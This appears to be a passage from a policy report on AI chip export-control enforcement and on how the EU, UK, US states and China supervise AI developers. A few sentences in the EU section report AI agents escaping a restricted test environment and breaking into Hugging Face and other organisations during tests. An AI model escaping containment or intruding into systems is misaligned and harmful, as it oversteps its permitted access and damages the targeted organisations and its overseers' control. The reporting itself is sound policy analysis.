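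Threatening a state's access to a market is the strongest form of outside pressure. In April 2015 the European Commission threatened to ban seafood from Thailand because the country did so little about illegal fishing. Thailand responded by rewriting its fisheries law, putting tracking devices on its larger boats and opening inspection centers at its ports. The Commission withdrew the threat in January 2019. Support for strict rules then weakened, and a few years later, after lobbying by the fishing industry, Thai legislators moved to loosen the law.

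The American threat has two further weaknesses. Under licensing, a hosting country may leave the checks to BIS and the exporters instead of building its own capacity. The exception for US companies also spares many of the most valuable investors. Malaysia's government, for example, has less to lose than the total investment suggests, because Western companies dominate the country's largest data centers, according to its second finance minister.

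American policy has also changed repeatedly. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and abandoned it that May. The replacement came 18 months later, as President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in China. A government that hires inspectors to satisfy Washington has to consider that a trade deal could make them unnecessary. Political turnover in another country can therefore discourage a government from investing in enforcement, just as turnover at home does.

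Other suppliers could make the policy more stable by joining it. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites economists' model-based estimate that coordinated controls reduce the targeted countries' imports substantially more than American controls alone. The estimate concerns countries that sell the goods, not those that host them. But a rule backed by several countries would be harder for any one president to trade away, and a hosting country would have fewer places to buy chips without conditions.

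Market access is therefore the most likely of the three to produce lasting capacity, but only if the supplier publishes what a country must do to keep its access, tests the results, and keeps testing after the first success. Aid would then help countries pass the tests. Without tests, the easiest response is to pass a statute and set up a permit system without building the capacity to enforce them.

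Enforcement capacity is also more likely to survive if the host country has its own use for it. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty includes electricity consumption, which its grid planners need to know. Officials who visit data centers to check power use could count the chips on the same visit, and Malaysia would still need these officials if the American rule ended.

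## Why did US enforcement of chip export controls stay small, and what changed?

BIS expects Singapore and Malaysia to find out where American chips go, but until recently it could do little checking there itself. In December 2024 it had 11 export control officers to visit buyers around the world, according to Madhani and Boak's *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia* (2024). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) put the number for all of East, South and Southeast Asia at six, and cited a report that BIS had two Mandarin speakers. AI chips are only one of hundreds of technologies the agency has to police. It had fewer than 600 employees for all of them, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*.

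### A small agency with more to do

BIS's budget was about $191 million in 2024. Madhani and Boak describe it as essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that it grew 52% after inflation between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. The two claims start from different years, and 2013 was a low starting point because Congress took back $8.2 million of that year's money.

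BIS gained 182 positions over the period, but 104 of them went to an office that does other work, keeping risky foreign technology out of American supply chains. The two offices that license exports and enforce the rules grew from 388 positions to 465, or 20%, while licence applications rose by 53%. Nearly all the new posts in these two offices were in enforcement, which grew from 171 positions to 247, though enforcement staff also had far more to enforce.

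About 60% of the budget growth came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, including $22 million of emergency money after Russia invaded Ukraine. BIS spent the increase mainly on controls against Russia and on the new supply-chain office. The first broad controls on AI chips for China, introduced in October 2022, brought no comparable expansion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not make a strong case for more money. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had no current long-term workforce plan, having last made one in 2016, and could not document how it decided how many positions to request each year. A sceptical legislator could reasonably have asked what the extra staff would do.

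A shortage of money explains only part of what BIS failed to do. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) blamed Congress for a "shoestring budget" and noted that the agency's core computer systems dated from 2006. But it also criticised BIS for letting chip companies decide how to comply, requiring no outside review of their programmes, and seldom charging them with knowing violations. BIS already had the authority to be stricter, and some stricter measures would have needed few extra staff. The criticism is more credible because the subcommittee's Democratic staff wrote it while a Democrat was president.

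### What Congress has paid for

The Trump administration asked for much more money for BIS while cutting other agencies. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, it requested $303 million, partly to pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to Mondaq. That was 23% more than in 2024, but the increase was only about two fifths of what the administration wanted.

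In April 2026 the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to fund the full increase. Enforcement at BIS therefore has some organised supporters, although Olson's theory would predict few.

By 30 November 2026 Congress had passed none of its twelve fiscal 2027 spending bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million, but it is still a draft. A stopgap law keeps most agencies at roughly their 2026 budgets until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for another stopgap until 31 March 2027. By then Democrats will control both chambers and may write a different bill.

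Published figures for the enforcement share differ because they cover different things. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, put his unit's funding at $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the whole agency, told a House committee that the unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026. He said the 2027 request would raise these to $301 million and 669 positions (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

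The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives a figure of $158 million for 2026. This was an estimate made before Congress decided, and it covers only spending classified as defence. The nearly $152 million in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) would pay for 290 new agents and 23 support specialists. Adding the 57 analysts listed in Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives 370 new positions, exactly the increase Kessler described. Mondaq's figure of $255 million for enforcement in 2027 is harder to reconcile with these figures, but it may leave out overheads that Kessler included.

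BIS also investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president can then impose tariffs under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. Kessler asked for another $20 million for this work, which would pay for 40 analysts. The investigations give a president who likes tariffs a further reason to support the agency, but these analysts would not look for smuggled chips.

### Why fines do not measure compliance

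Penalties rose far faster than staff or inspections. The table's figures for penalties and indictments come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, and its other figures come from the sources above.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $191 million (fiscal 2024) | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | +23% |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 (fiscal 2026) | +21% |
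| Export control officers abroad | 11 (December 2024) | 25 (fiscal 2026) | More than doubled |
| End-use checks | 1,509 (2023) | 1,840 (fiscal 2025) | +22% |
| Indictments | 112 (2024) | 162 (2025) | +45% |
| Civil penalties | $10 million (2024) | $108 million (2025) | 11 times |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million (2024) | $216 million (2025) | 36 times |

Civil and criminal penalties together came to about $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. A few large cases account for much of the increase. Cadence, which sells software for designing chips, paid a civil penalty of $95 million in 2025, or 88% of that year's civil total. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million. *More Guards, No Guides* puts all civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 at just over $258 million, so the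 other cases added very little. Neither company's case was about AI chips.

BIS also began to read the law more broadly. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) explains that the Cadence settlement relied on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness that a violation was highly probable, as well as what it actually knew. BIS had signalled this approach in guidance from July and October 2024, under President Biden. A broader reading lets officials prove more cases with the same evidence and staff.

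Even a steady series of small cases would be hard to interpret, because total fines depend on the number of violations, the share that officials prove and the average fine. For example, if exporters commit 1,000 violations a year, officials prove 2% of them and the average fine is $1 million, fines total $20 million. If officials start proving 10% and exporters respond by halving their violations, fines rise to $50 million. If violations then drop to 100, with officials still proving 10%, fines fall to $10 million even though compliance has improved.

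The number of end-use checks measures effort, and it covers all controlled goods, not only chips. Officers made 1,786 of the 1,840 checks after the goods had shipped, and a dishonest buyer can prepare for such a visit. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers to China through Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, the indictment describes about $2.5 billion of sales to a company in the region and $510 million of equipment that went on to China. The defendants allegedly deceived auditors by setting out substitute servers and moving identification labels onto them, which would also have fooled an inspector who trusted the labels.

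### How many chips reach China?

The number of restricted chips that reach China would measure compliance better, but nobody has counted them. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from press reports, allowing for doubts about whether the reports were true. If their range is right, smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a median estimate of 10%.

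They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. But sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so this is weak support for the estimate. In 2023, their median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips. Their later median is 11 times as high, which shows how little anyone knew about the scale of smuggling when the controls were new.

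Later estimates are higher but harder to check. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production and destinations, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China in recent years. Tom's Hardware converts this into about 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million of the older H200s. These counts assume that the figure covers only the chips' own power, and would be considerably lower if it includes cooling and other equipment. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports an Epoch AI range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips up to the end of 2025.

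These totals cover different periods, so they do not show whether smuggling rose or fell as enforcement became stricter. But the penalties were small compared with the value of the chips. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million, nearly 20 times the penalties from all BIS cases in 2024. The median of 140,000 would cost $4.3 billion.

### Who wanted the sales to continue?

Nvidia had by far the most money at stake. According to the Observer, customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of its revenue, or about 8%, in the three months to 26 July 2026. That was more than 30 times BIS's budget for the whole year.

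In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for advanced chips. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the measure from that year's defence bill. Banks later claimed that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose him. He is not a neutral source, but the measure's removal is undisputed.

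The lobbying was about which chips Nvidia could sell, not how many inspectors BIS could hire. A chip maker has no need to attack the inspectorate when few people are trying to enlarge it. Exporters in general also have little reason to defend its budget. *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the 2027 budget request focuses on enforcement and includes no promise of faster licences for them.

The government's own sales policy further complicated enforcement. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The same day, the Justice Department announced a smuggling case that involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Prosecutors called such chips a threat to national security in the wrong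 hands while the president was preparing to license sales of the H200.

The government's possible revenue from chip sales to China was large compared with the cost of enforcement. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the Chinese market in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. A 25% government share of all those sales would have been $600 million, more than BIS requested for a full year. In November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China, so the government could not count on this income.

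Charging for licensed sales could strengthen or weaken enforcement. Smugglers pay the government nothing and compete with licensed sellers, so officials have a financial reason to catch them. But officials also gain when the largest seller does well in China. Selling licenses for a chip also makes it harder to persuade Malaysia or an American jury that the chip is dangerous.

Federal departments also disagreed over licence conditions. The Defense, Energy and State Departments review licence applications along with BIS. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply. The dispute matters for enforcement because inspectors can only hold a buyer to conditions in the licence.

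### The Megaspeed affair

These conflicts became public in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its current name in March 2023. Trade records show that it has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

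The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales data in May 2025. Officials visited the company that June, and the Justice Department then took the lead. The two departments gave this chronology in a joint statement in November 2026 confirming a criminal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. *The New York Times* had raised the possibility of smuggling more than a year earlier, in an October 2025 investigation that Shilov summarised in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

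The affair became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when the *Times* reported that US officials believed a former Megaspeed executive had passed information to Beijing. She knew Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later with President Trump's help.

The table separates what officials have confirmed from what is still in dispute.

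| Claim | Who makes it | Response or status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed is under criminal investigation | Justice and Commerce Departments | Official; their statement announced no charges against the company |
| Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 | Justice and Commerce Departments | Official, though Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a partner in November 2026 |
| A Malaysian subsidiary received Nvidia chips for eight more months | *The New York Times* | Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission |
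| Megaspeed's chips went to China | Press reports; US officials suspect it | Megaspeed says it takes compliance seriously; Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion |
| A former executive worked for Chinese intelligence | Unnamed US officials | Beijing denies it; the attorney general said there were no conclusions yet |
| The Commerce Department obstructed action against Megaspeed | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | An accusation from a rival department |

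Bessent's accusation concerned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal* reports that Bessent said the Treasury, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. If he is right, officials had the authority to list Megaspeed and at least some of the evidence, but the department in charge did not want to act, and more inspectors would not have changed that.

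Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had counted every chip at Megaspeed. Even if it had, the count might not have settled the case, because Chinese companies could have rented the chips over the internet. Such rentals were apparently legal before the American rule of November 2026.

### Three bills and a software requirement

A year after the GAIN AI Act failed, Congress was close to passing three stricter measures. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Her sources were anonymous, and the final text was not yet public. Neither chamber had passed the bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

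The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's latest proposal, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to such chips in foreign data centers. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies. Legislators have softened one part of the bill, replacing a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get permission.

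Only the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks, is mainly about verification. Its version for the defence bill would let the Commerce Department require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking. This would give BIS information it now lacks, but someone would still have to investigate the chips that failed to report.

On 30 November 2026, before any law required it, Nvidia announced that customers outside the United States that rent out computing power would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which had been optional. The announcement came three days before Huang appeared at a Senate hearing on export controls. The US government could use the software's location data for audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

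The announcement suggests that the objection was at least partly about cost or sales. It may also help Nvidia shape the eventual rule, because officials would find it easiest to accept a system that is already running. But a company requirement is weaker than a legal one, because Nvidia can change its terms and would be collecting evidence about its own customers.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which is not among the three measures, would improve detection by rewarding people who report violations. Senators from both parties introduced it in April 2025. Grunewald and Fist recommend such a programme, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission that has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Informants would be particularly useful for detecting chip smuggling, because employees of a trading company know where its servers went and officers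 abroad often do not.

The defence bill alone would not add staff at BIS, because Congress sets the agency's budget in a separate spending bill, which was much further from passing. Legislators could therefore give BIS two new sets of sales restrictions and a tracking rule to write while its budget stayed near $235 million.

### Which explanation fits best?

A common threat is the explanation closest to Besley and Persson's theory, and support for the three bills crosses party lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs all of them, including the one from Banks. The theory explains the timing less well. Both parties already saw China as a rival in October 2022, but BIS still had $191 million in 2025.

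Emergency money for enforcement arrived within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, probably in part because the damage was easier to see than the damage from chips smuggled to China. Grunewald and Fist point out that investigators could trace smuggled chips to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons that contained them. Investigators can't trace chips in Chinese data centers this way. Legislators may need visible evidence of a threat before they will fund enforcement.

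The change of administration better explains the budget requests. The large increases began with the first BIS request of Trump's second term, and Kessler contrasts his agency's penalties with the "anemic" ones before. But the broader reading of the law began under Biden, and major cases take years to build, so some of the penalties the new officials collected came from cases their predecessors had prepared.

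The same administration also weakened the agency. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes significant staff turnover and less contact with the public. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, blamed the agency's problems on leaders' "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff" in *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). Her criticism is partisan, but losing experienced officials would undo some of the benefit of a larger budget. The administration also relaxed the rule by allowing H200 sales while asking for more people to enforce it.

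Enforcement revenue seems to have been used to justify expanding enforcement more than it caused the expansion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in between three and ten times their cost each year. In fiscal 2025 the unit cost $87 million and its cases produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, or 3.2 times as much. In 2024 the penalties would not have covered its costs. The return depends on one or two very large settlements, and hiring 290 more agents may not produce another as large as the one with Cadence.

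Revenue is also less likely to have been the original motive because the administration had asked for its first large budget increase by June 2025, before the Cadence settlement that July. The IRS's experience is another reason to doubt it, since profitable audits did not protect that agency's budget.

The Megaspeed scandal probably helped a group of export control bills survive the last stage of negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed, though it came too late to explain either budget request. Nvidia was in a weak position to lobby while Congress was questioning its chief executive. A House committee had advanced the bills in April 2026, six months before the scandal, and they were ready for legislators to adopt. This fits Kingdon's view that a crisis helps those who already have a proposal. The midterm elections fell between the two Decembers and may have contributed too, so the comparison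 is suggestive at best.

Most plausibly, rivalry with China made enforcement acceptable to both parties, a new administration decided to ask for the money, and the scandal weakened the main opponent of stricter rules. These changes had not yet produced a large agency. If Congress passes the defence bill but extends the 2026 budget until March, BIS will begin work on chip tracking with about 300 enforcement positions in total to cover all the controlled technologies the United States exports.

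## What have other authorities built to supervise AI developers?

BIS polices the sale of chips, while other authorities supervise the companies that train models on them. The European Union passed a law before looking for people who could enforce it, whereas Britain has hired such people but not yet passed a law. Several American states have written duties for developers but employ few people to check compliance. China reviews AI services before the public can use them.

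| Authority | Legal powers | Staff and budget | Who pays | Protection from political change | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, order changes, fine | Over 140 staff, over 40 in the safety unit (2026) | EU budget | A regulation that is hard to repeal | Information requests since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | Over 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year (2025) | Taxpayers | No statute, but it survived a change of government | Tests and published findings |
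| California | Attorney general can sue | No dedicated inspectorate | State budget | Statute that Congress could override | Duties in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Supervisory office; attorney general can sue | Office still new | Charges on developers | Statute that Congress could override | Duties start in January 2027 |
| China's internet regulator | Review services before launch, remove them later | No separate figure for AI | State budget | One ruling party | Over 3,500 AI products by June 2025 |
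| White House accord | None | None | Companies | None, since it is voluntary | None |

### The European AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and fine their providers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports. A company that refuses access risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

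The Commission's AI Office has few people to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament before August that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people, and tportal put it at 37. The higher, official figure came first, so the gap probably reflects different ways of counting, not growth.

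Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's recruitment problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. The office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience, who had worked on telecoms policy but not directly on AI safety. The office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

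The EU's budget rules made its AI Office harder to staff. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and the 2021–2027 plan predated the office. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission was not counting on additional funding under that plan. The Commission expected to need about 100 people, and planned to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own departments. A long budget protects existing agencies from sudden cuts like those at the IRS, but leaves little money for agencies that were not foreseen when it was set.

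On 31 July 2026 the European Commission announced 38 more staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) linked the additional staff to that month's incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. But the Commission had asked for 38 additional posts in November 2025, in a financial statement attached to its proposed amendments to the AI Act. If these are the same posts, as the matching number suggests, the incidents did not prompt them.

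Most of the 38 would also do different work from the safety unit's. The statement, published by the Council of the EU, assigns them to AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, or AI inside the largest online platforms. The Commission estimated that this work needed 53 people, 15 of whom could move from other tasks, and would cost about €7.7 million in 2027. Most of the money would come from the Digital Europe Programme, whose purposes include speeding up the development and use of AI.

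Forty-three of the 53 would be contract staff, and five would be experts on loan from national governments. Staff costs for these 48 come to about €101,000 per person per year. An engineer would take home less than that, and AI companies pay several times as much. The statement includes no fee-funded posts, so developers would not pay for the office's new supervisors.

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In one set, the office asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had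 neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. It is unclear whether the same rule applies to models, so companies may not have had to answer the first requests.

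In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken any of those steps.

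The July incident also exposed a gap in the Commission's legal authority that more staff would not close. Agents running on OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarizing reporting by *The New York Times*, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission could ask how OpenAI controls its released models, but its authority over the test itself was doubtful.

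Verification of compute also remains weak. According to the open letter, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check their claims about compute use. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is developing secure environments in which it can test models itself. Officials could use these to see what a finished model can do, but not whether its developer had understated the size of the training run.

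The EU AI Act is well protected from political change, because amending it takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. These institutions can still agree to weaken it, and in 2026 they postponed its rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Enforcement is more exposed to political pressure than the rules are. The AI Office is part of a Commission department, not an independent agency, and the Commission both decides on fines and negotiates trade with the United States. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive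 dialogue" with providers. That may be sensible for a small team, but it may also reflect fear of American retaliation.

### Britain's experts without powers

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is part of the science ministry. In 2025 it reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It offered senior specialists salaries of up to £145,000, far above normal civil service pay, and recruited from the leading AI companies.

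The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and looks for ways around their safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily. It has no statutory power to enter a data center, demand a training log or stop a release. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK still relied on its existing sectoral regulators in August 2026.

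In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained why the UK would bring in public experts before writing AI laws. He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and argued that companies should not be left to assess their own systems. The government could also set up a team of experts within months without passing a bill, and it hoped that waiting to legislate would attract AI companies that disliked regulation.

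The institute's work with the intelligence agencies also helped, because they know more about weapons and cyberattacks than a company does. A developer that grants access gets expert testing in return, and the government learns about threats it would have to track anyway. The institute is therefore useful even if Parliament never passes a law on frontier AI, much as the disease detectives were useful without a biological attack.

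Voluntary access has limits. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer that had allowed anything close to testing before release, although the companies had promised cooperation at a summit the previous autumn. Access later improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a developer still decides which version the testers see and for how long. Testers who find a serious flaw can tell the company, ministers or the public, but they cannot order the company to fix it.

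The institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so it had reason to keep the experts. Like CAISI in the United States, the institute then shifted its focus towards security. Its survival fits de Figueiredo's argument that parties spare a programme they can both use. But no statute establishes the institute, so a future minister could close it or cut its budget without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

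### The American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so many of the binding rules come from states, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and each law assigns the job of checking those developers to a different party.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. Large frontier developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

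In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a board for frontier models and required annual audits by outside firms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which passed a year later, included neither. The general state budget pays for the officials who receive the reports and the lawyers who might sue. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a new coding model, and OpenAI denied the allegation. The group relied on documents that OpenAI had published, and SB 53 makes such evidence easier to find.

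Two other California bills would have the state oversee private certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to register with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints. Neither bill had become law when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Both would require fewer public engineers than direct inspection, but the state would still need staff able to recognise a poor audit.

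New York's RAISE Act comes closer to creating a regulator, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise large developers and publish annual reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

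That department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, and the amended law extends these charges to AI developers. The office will therefore depend less on the state budget than California's enforcers do. It also joins an agency with experienced examiners, although bank examination does not teach the skills needed to read AI training logs.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, which gives companies and auditors time to prepare. By then the state will need officials who can tell whether an audit was thorough.

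Congress could pre-empt all three laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order cannot void a state law by itself. Congress had not enacted pre-emption by November 2026, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). The pre-emption proposals it reviews focus on AI development and exempt states' own purchases of AI, so they threaten laws like these more than rules on how a state agency uses a chatbot.

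The threat can discourage hiring even if Congress never acts. In the earlier example, an inspectorate useful only in a crisis was worth 1.25 times its cost. If a state saw more than a 20% chance of losing its authority before the crisis, the inspectorate would be worth less than it cost, and the state would not build it. Charging developers, as New York does, reduces the loss to taxpayers but does not give specialists much job security.

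### China's review of AI services

China's main AI supervisor is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs internet censorship. Its rules of August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company needs the regulator's approval before it offers such a chatbot to the public.

A technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to check samples of its training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops companies from passing by making the model refuse everything.

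The company submits its results to a local office of the CAC, where officials may question the model themselves. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. In a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products by June. No Western authority has intervened nearly as often. But the total includes small apps and sites that offered illegal functions, so it is poor evidence of how closely China supervises its leading developers.

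Most of these checks concern content. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, but its first risk category is material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The filing requirement has no compute threshold. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could do a very large training run for internal use without filing.

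China has developers whose training runs would be worth checking. By mid-2026 their leading models were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Chinese agencies also collect some of the information a compute regulator would need. Commercial data centers require a telecoms licence, large projects go through an energy review, and customs officers look for smuggled chips. These agencies are interested in energy use, industrial policy and dependence on American suppliers. They could probably find a large cluster faster than most governments could, but the published rules set no limit on training for them to enforce.

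Besley and Persson's model can explain China's emphasis on content. A party secure in power benefits from censors every day but would gain little from inspectors who guard against rare catastrophes. China's investment in AI supervision is therefore weak evidence that its government would also pay to verify a limit on compute, even though it has the legal power and the officials to start quickly.

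### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole process.

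The accord leaves all of this work to the companies. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company's auditors report to its own directors, and the one-page text sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

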